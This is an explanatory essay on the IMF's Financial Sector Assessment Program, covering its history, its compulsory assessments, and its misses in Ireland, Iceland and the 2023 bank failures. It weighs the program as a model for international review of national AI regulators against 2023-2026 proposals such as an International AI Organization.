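# The IMF Financial Sector Assessment Program as a Model for Reviewing AI Regulators

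## How the IMF began to assess financial supervisors, 1999 to 2009

In 1999, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank started the Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP), in which their teams examine a country's financial sector and the public bodies that supervise it. National bodies now oversee AI too, and when one of them does its job badly, people in other countries can suffer. Finance had that problem first and has a system for examining its supervisors, which raises the question of whether a similar system could examine the bodies that oversee AI.

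### Where the program came from

The IMF monitors the economies of its member countries and lends to those that run short of foreign currency. The monitoring is called Article IV surveillance, after the article of the IMF's founding treaty under which members accept it. Until the mid-1990s, it covered budgets, interest rates, trade and exchange rates. Towe (2024) recounts in *The IMF and Its Mandate* that IMF staff often turned to a country's banks only once the banks were in trouble.

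Mexico's debt crisis of 1994–95 prompted the IMF to write its first guidance for staff on monitoring financial systems. Then weaknesses in Thailand's financial system triggered speculative attacks on its currency, and the crisis spread quickly through East Asia. In a review for the IMF and World Bank's *The Financial Sector Assessment Program After Ten Years* (2009), the outside consultant Larry Promisel contrasted these crises with those in Latin America in the 1980s, which had grown out of macroeconomic imbalances. The crises of the 1990s began largely inside the financial sector, which the IMF's regular reviews hardly covered.

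The IMF is responsible for the stability assessment, which covers the main near-term risks, the quality of supervision and other stability policies, and the authorities' ability to manage a crisis. In developing and emerging market countries, the World Bank, which lends for development, also leads a second assessment of what the financial sector needs to grow and serve more people. The IMF works alone in advanced economies.

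Legally, the FSAP began as technical assistance, which the IMF provides when a member asks for it. *Financial Sector Assessment Program* (Goldsbrough 2006), an evaluation for the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, called the legal position "a nuanced one". The findings feed into Article IV surveillance, which every member must accept, but no member had to agree to an FSAP assessment during the program's first decade.

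### One assessment, step by step

Any member country can start the procedure by requesting an assessment, according to the IMF's *Financial Sector Assessment Program*, a page of common questions and answers last updated in November 2021. Requests usually exceed what the teams can handle, so the IMF gives priority to countries that matter most to the world financial system, look vulnerable, or have a major reform under way. The country can propose topics, and the team covers them if it has enough staff.

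The authorities then set up a secretariat with a coordinator from each agency. The team sends questionnaires at least two months before the visit and expects answers a month before it arrives. The questionnaires include requests for the data on individual banks that the team needs for stress tests. If the team will grade supervision against an international standard, the supervisor also sends it a written self-assessment before the visit.

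An IMF core team has a mission chief and at least four or five other members, and the World Bank sends about as many people when it takes part. Big financial systems need far larger teams. Caprio (2018), in *Assessing the FSAP*, counted 48 people on the team for China's 2017 assessment, 15 of them from the World Bank. A first assessment normally takes two missions of about two weeks each, and a later one takes one. Goldsbrough's team put the average direct cost of a first assessment after 2003 at about $668,000, of which the IMF paid $438,000.

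During the mission, the team meets the central bank, the government, the supervisory agencies, banks and other firms, and trade associations. Much of the preparation goes into the stress tests, which estimate how a bad recession or a fall in house prices would affect banks' capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. In a bottom-up test, each bank calculates the effect on its own books. In a top-down test, the central bank or the team calculates the effect on all banks from the data it holds.

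Supervisors give the assessment team bank-by-bank balance sheets and sometimes samples of their examination reports on individual banks. The team does not share these records with other IMF staff or with the Executive Board, the directors who represent the member countries and run the IMF's business. When the team presents results for single institutions, it calls them "Bank A" and "Bank B". It will sign a confidentiality protocol if the authorities want one.

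Four kinds of document come out of the work, and the rules for each are different.

| Document | Contents | What the authorities may correct | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aide-mémoire | Main findings and recommendations, for the authorities | Factual errors and omissions of relevant factors | Never |
| Technical notes | Analysis of selected topics | The same | The country decides |
| Detailed assessment reports | Compliance with a standard | The same | The country decides |
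| Financial System Stability Assessment (FSSA) | Key findings, for the Executive Board | Facts only, and only after the Board has the text | Normal, but the country can refuse |

The authorities can argue with the team over the detailed papers but cannot negotiate the wording of the summary, the FSSA, before the Board gets it. The Board discusses the FSSA together with the country's Article IV report. The country may ignore the recommendations, but later Article IV and FSAP teams must tell the Board what the country did about them.

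### Grading a supervisor

A standard for supervisors applies to the public authority that enforces rules on firms, such as a requirement that banks hold capital worth at least 8 percent of their assets, weighted for risk. For banking, this standard is the Basel Core Principles, issued by a committee of central banks and supervisors that meets in Basel. Principle 2 in the current version requires the supervisor to have operational independence, a budget that does not undermine that independence, enough resources for the job, and legal protection for its staff. It also requires the supervisor to be accountable for how it uses its independence and resources.

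An assessor who applies this principle reads the law on who can dismiss the head of the agency and why. The assessor then has the harder task of finding out whether ministers or banks interfere in practice, and whether the agency pays well enough to keep people who understand a large bank. The assessor gives each principle one of four grades: compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant. A supervisor can fail Principle 2 even if every bank in the country meets the 8 percent rule, because the banks may just be having a good year.

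One or two people usually assess a country against each standard. Boher and Low (2023) assessed Iceland's bank supervision against the whole set of principles during a mission from 21 November to 9 December 2022. Similar standards exist for the supervision of securities markets and insurance. A country can decline a graded assessment, called a Report on the Observance of Standards and Codes, even where the stability assessment is now compulsory.

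Goldsbrough found two weaknesses in how teams used the grades. Reports focused too much on how many principles a country fully or largely met, although one of the remaining gaps might be the one that mattered. Assessors also generally distinguished the law from its application, but often did not stress how much a weak institution could undermine a good law.

An FSAP team consists of IMF and World Bank staff and specialists they recruit, often from other countries' central banks and supervisory agencies. These specialists work for the team and not for their governments, so the FSAP is not strictly a peer review, in which officials of other countries do the examining. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international rules against money laundering, uses peer review in its mutual evaluations. Goldsbrough placed the FSAP's element of peer review at the end, when the FSSA goes to the Executive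 Board. Other governments' representatives read a summary there but never see a bank's file, which probably makes it easier for a supervisor to open its files to the team. The drawback is that the governments under assessment own the assessors' employer, and some have a great deal of influence over it.

### The countries that stayed out

By the end of the IMF's 2005 financial year, teams had completed or begun 111 assessments, a high number for a voluntary program only six years old. But Goldsbrough found that 20 to 25 percent of the countries that were systemically important, or had vulnerable financial systems, had never had an assessment because they had not volunteered. Many assessments of other countries in this group were going out of date, largely because the authorities had not asked for new ones.

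The United States was the most important country that had not taken part. According to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's 2011 evaluation of the years before the financial crisis, the IMF asked repeatedly between 2004 and 2007, but the US authorities did not agree. By Caprio's account, they apparently thought an FSAP would add little because so many analysts already followed American financial firms. China and Indonesia had not taken part either. Assessments of all three countries were still in preparation in mid-2009, ten years after the program began. The IMF published its first assessment of the United States in 2010 and of China in 2011.

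The 2006 evaluation was mostly favourable about the program's work in the countries that took part. Goldsbrough's team studied 25 assessments in depth and surveyed the authorities. It found that the program had clearly improved the IMF's understanding of financial sectors and was useful to governments mainly as an expert second opinion, sometimes on subjects officials had treated as taboo. Financial markets reacted little to the published reports.

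The evaluators also found faults that became more important two years later. Many teams presented stress tests as a "black box", explaining too little about the limits of the data and the choice of shocks, and some avoided politically sensitive shocks such as a government default. Few teams examined risks from abroad closely. The Article IV report, which the Board tended to discuss, sometimes left out warnings that were in the FSSA. This happened with the Dominican Republic, where a banking crisis began less than a year after the FSAP.

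To address non-participation, Goldsbrough recommended that IMF management tell the Board which countries most needed an assessment, whether or not they had volunteered. Countries could still have declined to be assessed.

### Ireland and Iceland before the crash

An IMF team visited Dublin in March 2006 to update Ireland's first assessment, and that summer it reported that the "outlook for the financial system is positive". The Houses of the Oireachtas, Ireland's parliament, published the stress-test appendix in the evidence accompanying its *Report of the Joint Committee of Inquiry into the Banking Crisis* (2016), so readers can see how the team reached that conclusion.

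Eleven lenders with 95 percent of the mortgage market took part in the stress test. In the harsher of two scenarios, world trade fell, the euro rose by 25 percent and house building dropped from 80,000 to 50,000 units. Irish output in this scenario shrank by 4.8 percent in 2008 and unemployment reached 9.7 percent. The central bank put the joint probability of these shocks at less than 1 percent. When the banks ran the scenario on their own books, bad loans rose, but by 2008 their capital ratios were 1.3 percentage points higher than without the recession. Lending had slowed, so they had fewer assets to hold capital against, and they had also assumed that they would lose no more on each bad loan in a slump than in a boom. The appendix explains the second assumption.

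The top-down tests had a different problem because Ireland had been growing for so long that its data contained no recession from which to estimate losses. The team instead used a model of 496 banks from 15 European Union countries, in which even doubling defaults lowered the average capital ratio by only about half a percentage point. A separate test covered house price falls of up to 55 percent, and the team concluded that banks' buffers could cope with those too. Irish house prices later fell by about half, but the banks' worst losses came from loans to property developers, which the test of home mortgages did not cover.

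In one set of results, four banks would fall below the 8 percent capital minimum if they had to sell their bonds at a 20 percent discount, as they might if other lenders stopped funding them. The overall verdict was still that "the banking sector seems resilient to severe shocks".

Ireland's supervisor also got top marks against the Basel Core Principles, although it was not enforcing its own regulations. Caprio gave the example of Anglo Irish Bank, a fast-growing lender that was breaking its own lending criteria. The regulator wrote to the bank's management about its concerns, waited two and a half years for a reply and took no other action. For a program that sets out to assess supervisors, this is a worse miss than the stress tests. Nobody could have known in 2006 how deep the recession would be, but an assessor who asked for the right file could have found something like the unanswered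 letter.

The warning signs in Iceland were much harder to overlook. In a few years, its banks' assets had grown from about the size of the country's annual output to more than nine times that. An IMF team visited in the early summer of 2008 and dated its update 19 August. The IMF's *Iceland* (2008) warned that the banks' capital "may not provide adequate buffers" in worsening markets. But the team also wrote that "stress tests suggest that the system is resilient" and that the banks were taking steps to manage their risks. The Board discussed the report on 10 September. In early October the three large banks collapsed. They made up nearly nine-tenths of the banking system, according to the Central Bank of Iceland's *Financial Stability*. The IMF did not publish the assessment until 8 December, according to the Central Bank's *The International Monetary Fund publishes reports on Iceland*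 (2008).

The IMF's general economists were more worried than its financial specialists. In their Article IV report of the same summer, they warned of "severe financial strain" if foreign funding stayed scarce. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office blamed the contrast on weak internal governance. In the Dominican Republic, the FSAP team had raised the alarm, but its warning was lost in the Article IV report, so neither channel was reliably better.

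Britain's assessment had come in February 2006. The IMF team noted the banks' growing dependence on wholesale funding (money from other financial firms rather than depositors) and the rise in subprime mortgages, but it called the banking system "one of the strongest among advanced economies". Some assessments were less reassuring. In May 2007 the team for Switzerland raised concerns about the high leverage and foreign exposure of the two largest banks, and according to an earlier study cited by Caprio, the 2006 assessment of Denmark gave a clear warning.

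### How the IMF explained the failures

IMF staff published a ten-year review of the program in 2009, and the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Weaknesses in FSAPs in Advanced Economies* quotes their explanations. The staff thought the lack of candour might come from "a desire of team members to avoid conflict with national officials", and wrote that the stress tests "did not provide significant insights regarding the crisis". The evaluators added that the shocks had been too mild, partly because the authorities were sensitive about them, and that the tests had missed liquidity risk, concentrated property lending and banks' off-balance-sheet exposures. Most teams had also considered only risks that began in the country they were assessing.

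A compulsory FSAP might not have prevented the largest failure, in the United States. It would have brought in financial specialists and probably given them data on individual banks. The economists who did the regular US surveillance had no such data, and the IMF Independent Evaluation Office found that they largely relied on the American authorities' own confidence. But IMF staff doubted that the FSAP's usual methods would have uncovered the subprime problem, and the British case supports them, since Britain had volunteered and still got a reassuring report. Nor would a compulsory FSAP obviously have removed another obstacle. Dhar (2010), in *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis*, found that some staff involved in the regular surveillance of the United States believed that challenging the authorities' views would damage their careers.

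Caprio traced the problem to a belief that systemic banking crises happened only in poor and middle-income countries, even though Japan and Sweden had both had them. Rich countries' regulation had been the model for the international standards, so an assessor who graded a rich country against those standards was, to some extent, comparing that regulation with itself.

Promisel's review for the IMF and World Bank, which looked at 31 mostly smaller or emerging economies, is more favorable. He found that recent assessments had generally covered the right topics and had helped some countries limit the damage, though the warnings were often late or made unclear by attempts to balance bad news with good. His figures also show that, of all the countries with an IMF standby loan on 1 June 2009, only Seychelles had never had an FSAP. This does not prove that assessments were useless, because the program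 gave priority to vulnerable countries, but it does show that having had one was not enough to keep a country out of trouble.

The Executive Board reviewed the program on 21 September 2009 and agreed that it had become an important instrument, according to the IMF's *Public Information Notice* (2009). The Bretton Woods Project, a watchdog group, was more critical. According to its *IFI financial sector assessments of limited use* (2009), an internal evaluation of the program's first ten years found that assessments ignored individual systemically important institutions and cross-border links. The group concluded that the program had failed to reflect reality, and it considered the program's voluntary nature an even more serious problem. A year later the Board made the stability assessment compulsory for 25 jurisdictions.

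## How assessment became compulsory for systemic economies, and what it achieved

### The decision of September 2010

On 21 September 2010, the IMF's Executive Board made the stability assessment compulsory for members with systemically important financial sectors, meaning those whose troubles could spread widely to other countries. According to the IMF's *Public Information Notice (PIN) No. 10/135* (2010), the Board did so because the FSAP, the IMF's best tool for examining a financial system, was voluntary, ran separately from the regular Article IV consultations, and took place every six to seven years on average in participating countries.

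IMF staff first proposed a three-year cycle because, as Towe explains, they wanted to catch new risks early. The Board settled on five years, partly because resources were limited, although some directors would have preferred three.

Making the assessments compulsory needed no new treaty, because every member had already accepted Article IV surveillance. The Board decided that this surveillance includes a stability assessment for any country with a systemically important financial sector. The decision therefore "does not impose new obligations on members", according to the text reprinted in the IMF's *2021 Financial Sector Assessment Program Review* (2021). The Board can change the rules by a majority of the votes cast, and no parliament has to ratify them. Governments that wanted to do the same in a field without such a treaty would have to negotiate one first.

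### How the IMF chooses the countries

In 2010, the IMF ranked 191 jurisdictions on an index built from 2008 data. The main component was the size of the financial sector, both in absolute terms and relative to the jurisdiction's output. The other was interconnectedness, measured from cross-border banking, portfolio investment and direct investment. The United Kingdom came first. The United States had the largest financial sector but ranked third because it had relatively fewer links abroad. Several euro area countries ranked high because the IMF counted their links with each other as cross-border.

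Assessment first became compulsory for the top 25 economies. According to an IMF (2010) press release, they accounted for almost 90 percent of the global financial system and included 15 members of the G20.

The Board replaced the index in December 2013. The financial crisis and the euro area's debt crisis had shown that shocks travel through many kinds of links, and the index mainly measured size and cross-border banking. The new method uses four networks of links between countries: what banks are owed across borders, holdings of foreign debt securities, holdings of foreign shares, and how closely national stock markets move together. IMF staff weight the financial holdings by the size of the economies and delete every link below a threshold. They look for groups in which every country still has a link to every other. These groups form the core of the network, and a country in the core of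 any network goes on the list.

In 2021, the Board kept this method but added a second, lower set of thresholds. Countries that meet only the lower thresholds must have an assessment every ten years.

| Network | Threshold for the five-year list | Threshold for the ten-year list |
|---|---|---|
| Bank claims | 1.75% | 0.85% |
| Debt securities | 1.50% | 0.60% |
| Shares | 1.50% | 0.60% |
| Stock market correlation | 3.00% | 2.10% |

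Poland shows how the method works. It was not in the top 25 in 2010, but it joined the list in 2013, when the IMF switched to network analysis. For the 2021 review, staff reapplied the method to the average of the latest five years of data. Poland was no longer in the core of any network at the higher thresholds, but it was in at least one core at the lower thresholds, so it moved to the ten-year list. The quality of Polish bank supervision was not a factor in these changes.

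| Decision | Every five years | Every ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 25: Australia, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Canada, China, France, Germany, Hong Kong, India, Ireland, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, Mexico, Netherlands, Russia, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, Turkey, United Kingdom, United States | None |
| 2013 | 29: the same, plus Denmark, Finland, Norway and Poland | None |
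| 2021 | 32: the 29 without Poland, plus Greece, Indonesia, Portugal and Saudi Arabia | 15: Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Czech Republic, Hungary, Malaysia, New Zealand, Peru, Philippines, Poland, Romania, Slovakia, South Africa, Thailand, United Arab Emirates |

Assessment is now mandatory for 47 jurisdictions. The IMF's web page *Mandatory Financial Stability Assessments under the FSAP* gives 33 on the five-year cycle, but this must be a slip for 32, the number in the 2021 review, because the page also gives 15 on the ten-year cycle and a total of 47. The Board expects to review the decision on mandatory assessments at least every five years, so the next review was due by May 2026.

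The method has had critics on the Board since 2013. According to the IMF's *Press Release No. 14/08* (2014), a few directors found it complex and less transparent than the index. Some worried that it left out countries that had suffered banking crises after 2008, and a few thought it could take vulnerability into account. In 2021, IMF staff defended their choice to measure how much damage a country's troubles would do elsewhere rather than how likely those troubles were. Assessments take a long time to prepare, so a list that changed with every credit boom would be hard to manage. Publicly naming a country as high-risk could also alarm markets and help bring on a crisis.

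These arguments are reasonable, but the choice left gaps. Greece and Portugal needed IMF loans during the euro area's debt crisis, yet they joined the compulsory list only in 2021, when neither had had an FSAP for more than ten years. Iceland is on neither list, so its 2022 assessment was voluntary.

### What a country can still refuse

A country on the list must go through the whole stability assessment, which since 2013 has also covered effects on other countries where relevant. National officials must be available to discuss all of it with IMF staff.

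Countries with systemic economies must undergo the assessment, but they can still block publication and ignore the advice. Under the IMF's founding treaty, members may also withhold information detailed enough to disclose the affairs of individual companies, which would include the bank-by-bank data that stress tests need. According to the IMF, almost all authorities now share such data for the tests.

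Graded assessments of supervision are voluntary too. The compulsory part examines how well supervisors work, but since 2017 teams have had formal criteria for choosing between a full graded assessment and a shorter technical note without grades. The choice depends partly on the sector's risks and on what has changed since the last graded assessment, and staff discuss it with the authorities. Recent FSAPs have averaged only about one full graded assessment each.

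*Participation in the Financial Sector Assessment Program*, a table by the Financial Stability Board (FSB) with information as of May 2024, shows the effect. The G20 set up the FSB in 2009 to coordinate national financial authorities. At the time of the table, the latest published grades for bank supervision dated from 2015 in the United States and from 2014 in Canada and Switzerland, though all three countries had had a stability assessment since. So a country can meet its five-year obligation while nobody grades its bank supervisor for a decade. This is probably the biggest gap in the compulsory system for anyone who wants to use the FSAP as a model for reviewing regulators, because the grades are the part that deals most directly with the regulator.

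The decision also sets no penalty for a country that delays or refuses. Under its founding treaty, the IMF can stop a member from borrowing if it breaks its obligations, and can eventually suspend its voting rights or require it to leave. But few of the large economies on the list expect to borrow, and it is hard to imagine the IMF expelling a major shareholder over a late assessment. The Financial Action Task Force's public blacklist is a stronger sanction.

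Participation still improved quickly. By early 2014, 24 of the first 25 jurisdictions had been assessed or were about to be, according to *IMF Broadens Financial Surveillance*. The United States and China, which had stayed out for the program's first decade, have both since had repeat assessments.

Keeping to the timetable has been harder. There is some slack, because each assessment is due by the country's first Article IV consultation after five years. Even so, of the 20 jurisdictions in the FSB table that have been on the compulsory list since 2010, seven had their next visit scheduled for a calendar year at least seven years after their last report. The pandemic probably explains part of this. Russia had the longest gap, with a report in July 2016 and the next visit listed for 2027.

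### The G20's promise and the FSB's peer reviews

The members of the FSB, which include all the G20 countries, had separately made a political promise, with no legal force, to undergo an FSAP every five years. Four G20 countries were not on the first compulsory list, so their records offer a small test of that promise. According to the IMF, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa took part voluntarily about every five years. The FSB's dates suggest that Indonesia's interval was closer to seven, with assessments in 2010 and 2017 and another visit listed for 2024. Argentina completed an assessment in 2013 but did not publish the report until 2016. Its next visit was listed for 2026 because its IMF loan program had made scheduling difficult. Three of the four countries therefore took part nearly as regularly under the promise as many others did under the legal duty.

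The FSB also runs peer reviews of what each member country has done about the advice in its FSAP. A review usually comes two or three years after the FSAP and covers a few topics in depth. The review team sends its report to an FSB committee, where the country answers questions from the other members, and the FSB then publishes it. This means a body other than the IMF does the follow-up, and regulators may find it harder to ignore colleagues who run similar agencies.

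Combining the two kinds of scrutiny has a drawback that a purely advisory body would not have. In its 2019 evaluation of financial surveillance, the IMF Independent Evaluation Office reported that officials at the FSB and the bodies that set financial standards valued the IMF's independence. IMF staff are further removed from the regulated firms than national regulators are, and so less exposed to political pressure. But some senior officials thought participants were less open about weaknesses in their own supervision when IMF staff were in the room, because the staff might pass the information to colleagues who monitor their countries.

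### What the assessments changed

Most of the evidence on results comes from surveys. In 2019, IMF staff questioned 131 officials from 75 jurisdictions, mostly central bankers and financial supervisors. Fifty-four percent said their country had mostly carried out the FSAP's recommendations, 43 percent said it had partly done so, and 3 percent said it mostly had not. In 2014, only about 30 percent had chosen "mostly". The IMF staff who lead the regular Article IV missions were less positive than the officials, and thought countries had at least partly carried out about three-quarters of the recommendations.

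These figures are weak evidence that the program changed policy. The officials were reporting on their own follow-up, the IMF staff were judging the IMF's influence, and "partly" could mean anything from a draft law to a nearly finished reform. The surveys also cannot show what governments would have done without an assessment. A supervisor may already have wanted a bigger budget and been glad to have the IMF recommend one.

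Asked what the FSAP was good for in their own jurisdiction, 89 percent of the officials chose independent evaluation, 71 percent policy recommendations and 60 percent the assessments against standards. Only 28 percent chose comparison with other countries. The main audience seems to be other officials, since four-fifths said that the FSAP had improved discussion among their financial authorities and only a tenth said that it had improved discussion between the authorities and the public.

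Jurisdictions on the compulsory list carried out slightly fewer recommendations than the rest. They most often cited technical disagreement with the advice, whereas other countries more often said that the assessment was too recent or that they lacked the capacity to act. This fits the limits of the 2010 decision, which got assessors into these countries but gave no one a reason to agree with them. It does not prove that compulsion makes advice less welcome, because the compulsory list is full of rich countries with large, confident regulators. Since 2021, the FSSA has included a short section on the authorities' views, so that readers can see where they disagree with the assessors.

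Money has been less of an obstacle than the Board feared. Before the 2021 review, the IMF ran 12 to 14 assessments a year, and the program took about 2.5 to 3 percent of its direct spending. Assessments of jurisdictions on the 2013 list took an average of 4.1 staff-years, compared with 1.5 for others, mostly because the listed jurisdictions had larger and more complex financial systems. The median assessment took the authorities about one staff-year of work. IMF staff estimated that expanding the list to 47 jurisdictions would add only one and a half staff-years a year, because most of the new ones already took part in the program.

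In 2013, most directors worried that compulsory assessments were crowding out voluntary ones. But 39 of the 71 assessments completed between the 2014 review and the end of 2020 were voluntary, and work started an average of about 12 months after a country's request.

### How long the findings last

Caprio, who studied the program for the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's 2019 evaluation, concluded that its findings on threats to stability can go out of date within 18 months to two years, or sooner, because banks can change the risks they take very quickly. A country assessed every five years would then have up-to-date findings at most two-fifths of the time, and a country assessed every ten years at most one-fifth of the time.

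The Article IV consultations are supposed to fill the gap. But Caprio and a separate IMF review both found that references to the FSAP in Article IV reports rise a lot in the year of the assessment and fall sharply the year after. The IMF's global monitoring did not reliably make up for this either. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office found that the twice-yearly *Global Financial Stability Report* had raised some problems early and influentially, such as China's shadow banks in 2013. But it had covered several other important risks only after they materialised, including the market turmoil that summer over the prospect of tighter American monetary policy.

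Caprio suggested keeping the compulsory five-year assessment, perhaps in a leaner form, for only the five most systemic jurisdictions. The IMF would assess a broader group of countries at intervals that depended on need, using analysis from its headquarters to decide where to look more closely. He also noted that national authorities had become much better at assessing their own risks since the crisis and held data that they could not legally share, which reduces what a visiting team can add. The Board took up the idea of linking frequency to importance when it created the ten-year list, but it extended compulsory assessment to 47 jurisdictions, not the five Caprio wanted.

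The longer list is easier to justify for reviewing supervision than for assessing risk. A four-year-old stress test is a poor guide to a bank's condition today, but a law that lets a minister dismiss the head of the supervisor is likely to still be in force after four years. An assessment every ten years could still be useful for finding faults of that kind, but much less so for checking whether the supervisor has kept up with a fast-changing industry.

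### Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse

In March 2023, both the United States and Switzerland were up to date on their compulsory assessments. Silicon Valley Bank, a mid-sized American lender, failed on 10 March after a run by its depositors. Nine days later, the Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to take over Credit Suisse, the country's second-largest bank. According to the FSB, the IMF had published its latest report on the United States in August 2020, two years and seven months before the failure. The latest Swiss report, from June 2019, was three years and nine months old. By Caprio's estimate, the risk findings in both reports had expired.

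The published grades for bank supervision were even older, about eight years for the United States and nine for Switzerland. Much of the law they covered may not have changed, but the grades could not reflect how supervisors had treated the two banks in the years before they failed. To judge that, an assessor would have had to look at recent supervisory files, as someone should have done with Anglo Irish Bank in 2006.

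These dates show that the five-year rule did not ensure a recent check of either supervisor. Whether the program missed the problems or the authorities ignored its advice depends on what the 2019 and 2020 reports said about supervision and the risks of rising interest rates and bank runs.

The assessors also did not return quickly after the two banks failed. The IMF can encourage a country to have an assessment ahead of schedule, but the country can decline. As of May 2024, more than a year after the failures, the next visit to Switzerland was planned for 2025 and the next to the United States for 2026.

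## Proposals for international review of national AI oversight since 2023

No published proposal appears to use the FSAP as a model for reviewing AI regulators. The closest proposals draw on bodies that examine how countries regulate airlines, shipping and money laundering, and the most detailed of these date from the summer of 2023.

That spring, three founders of OpenAI had suggested an agency for superintelligence along the lines of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs. UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon backed the idea, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). An IAEA for AI would inspect developers' systems itself. Other proposals would leave developers to national regulators and have an international body check the regulators.

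### Monitoring as an option

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) outlines four possible institutions. One of them, an Advanced AI Governance Organization, would set safety standards for the most capable models, help countries adopt those standards and possibly monitor whether they did. The paper suggests that monitoring might be necessary where countries have an incentive to undercut each other's rules.

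The proposals describe a range of methods. The mildest is for countries to report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. The most intrusive is for inspectors to visit large data centers. In between are reviews by bodies such as the FATF, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air safety, and its shipping counterpart, the International Maritime Organization. These bodies examine a country's rules and sometimes check how well the authorities enforce them. The FSAP would also belong in this middle group.

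The design would not oblige the leading AI countries to join. Ho and colleagues relied on inducements such as technical help and access to AI or computing power, and on the possibility that members would refuse AI imports from countries without a certificate. They also worried that international standards take a long time to negotiate, while frontier models become outdated and widely available within a year. A small club of like-minded countries could move faster but might find it harder to bring in others later.

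Speed may be less of a problem when reviewing regulators than when regulating models, because a regulator's independence and staffing change more slowly than the technology.

### Certification backed by trade

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a stronger scheme, in which an International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify jurisdictions (countries or other territories with their own AI rules). The IAIO would normally leave oversight of individual firms to the national regulator.

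Under the scheme, countries with leading AI industries first set up licensing and liability rules at home and help other countries build similar regulators. A group of them then creates the IAIO, which develops minimum standards with national regulators. It certifies jurisdictions that have put the standards into law and can reliably enforce them. The certifiers would probably also look at results, as the FATF does when it judges countries against 11 desired outcomes.

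Trager and colleagues suggested, as an example of a standard, that countries require a license for any frontier model whose training takes more than 10^24 calculations. Firms that train large models and data centers with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would also need licenses. A licensed data center could not rent computing power to an unlicensed developer.

To enforce certification, participating countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also refuse to export specialized chips to those jurisdictions. In a stricter version, the IAIO would certify only countries that had written these bans into their own law. This requirement is meant to address a common problem with international agreements, which is that punishing a rule-breaker is burdensome, so each government would rather leave it to another. With the bans already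 in law, punishment would happen by default, and a government would have to make a political effort to stop it.

Membership would be voluntary, but once most large markets had adopted the bans, a country that wanted to sell AI abroad would find it hard to stay out. The United States and China would face much less pressure, because other countries need access to their markets and technology. Trager and colleagues recognized part of this problem, writing that if one key country left, others might follow, and the strict version could weaken or collapse. The IMF, too, has little power over a large country that refuses an assessment.

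Tying trade to the results of a review would also put the assessors under pressure. Before 2008, IMF teams softened their findings partly to avoid conflict with national officials, even though no country stood to lose market access over a bad report. A certifier about to shut a major economy out of the AI trade would face far more lobbying.

The scheme includes a service for countries that cannot afford a capable AI regulator. At their request, the IAIO would monitor firms for them, while the home government kept the power to impose penalties. This would make it much cheaper for small countries to take part, but it would also create a conflict of interest, because the IAIO would be certifying countries partly on the basis of its own work. The FSAP avoids this conflict because the IMF does not supervise banks.

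Trager and colleagues wanted domestic regulators to oversee the most advanced firms, partly to keep international staff from learning technical secrets and passing them on. If the IAIO needed sensitive information, it could handle it as the IAEA handles national intelligence, through nondisclosure agreements and private briefings for a few trusted officials. They still expected the leading countries to withhold some information.

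This would protect secrets, but it could hide bad supervision. A reviewer who certified an AI regulator without reading its files on the largest developers could easily repeat the mistake the FSAP team made in Ireland.

Both 2023 papers had co-authors from AI companies that the regulators under review would supervise. The companies were Google DeepMind and OpenAI for Ho and colleagues, and Microsoft for Trager and colleagues.

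### Other models and later work

Also in 2023, the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman proposed a Geotechnology Stability Board modeled on the Financial Stability Board (FSB). It would mainly work to prevent crises caused by AI and coordinate the response to them. The FSB also reviews its members, and that function would be more useful to copy for checking regulators.

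*International AI Institutions*, a LawAI survey from the same year by Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, covered 49 proposals for new AI institutions. It listed the IMF and the World Bank among the models that deserved more attention, but for a different reason: both influence domestic policy by attaching conditions to loans and development funds. Such conditions would have little influence on the leading AI countries, which mostly do not need to borrow from either institution.

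Maas and Villalobos also warned that people who base plans on decades-old organizations often underestimate how much international politics has changed. Governments now tend to extend or adapt existing bodies, and the United States has moved away from treaties toward nonbinding agreements. The Carnegie Endowment likewise expected several overlapping institutions for AI rather than one central body.

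The Responsible AI Institute's *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7* proposes that the national AI safety institutes and the European AI Office cooperate as financial intelligence units do. To fight money laundering, the FATF encouraged countries to set up these units, which use similar methods to investigate suspicious payments and work with one another. Such cooperation could make national AI bodies easier to compare in a later review, but it does not ensure that anyone reviews them.

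The closest the AI literature comes to the FSAP is a chapter by the legal scholar Christina Parajon Skinner in Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of essays on what AI policy could learn from other fields. She describes how the FSB's country reviews follow up on FSAP advice but does not propose an AI version of the FSAP. She also describes how the Basel Committee, which issues the Basel Core Principles, sends teams from several countries to check whether a member has implemented its standards, then publishes a graded report.

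In the same collection, the political scientist Julia Morse argues that the right model depends on the obstacle to cooperation. If governments disagree about the risks, they first need a scientific panel like the UN's on climate change. If they agree on the risks and good practice would be enough, standards like those of the Basel Committee might work. If they expect some countries to ignore the standards, they need outside enforcement, as in aviation or money laundering. By this reasoning, an FSAP for AI would suit governments that want competent regulators but cannot easily see those regulators' weaknesses, though it would do little about a government that wanted a weak regulator.

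*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) develops criteria for comparing AI policy in China, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The criteria include whether the rules cover serious risks and whether the responsible institutions can carry out their commitments. Because the framework assesses policies as written, it could help with the first half of an official review, but not with finding out what a regulator does in practice.

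### How three bodies examine a country

The FATF, ICAO and the IMF all examine how national authorities do their jobs, but they go about it differently.

| | FATF mutual evaluation | ICAO safety audit | FSAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | Mainly officials of other countries; the IMF and World Bank also carry out some assessments | ICAO's auditors | IMF and World Bank staff and specialists they recruit |
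| Against what | The FATF's Recommendations, and 11 outcomes that show whether the rules work | ICAO's standards and recommended practices | The team's own analysis, plus a standard such as the Basel Core Principles if the country accepts a graded assessment |
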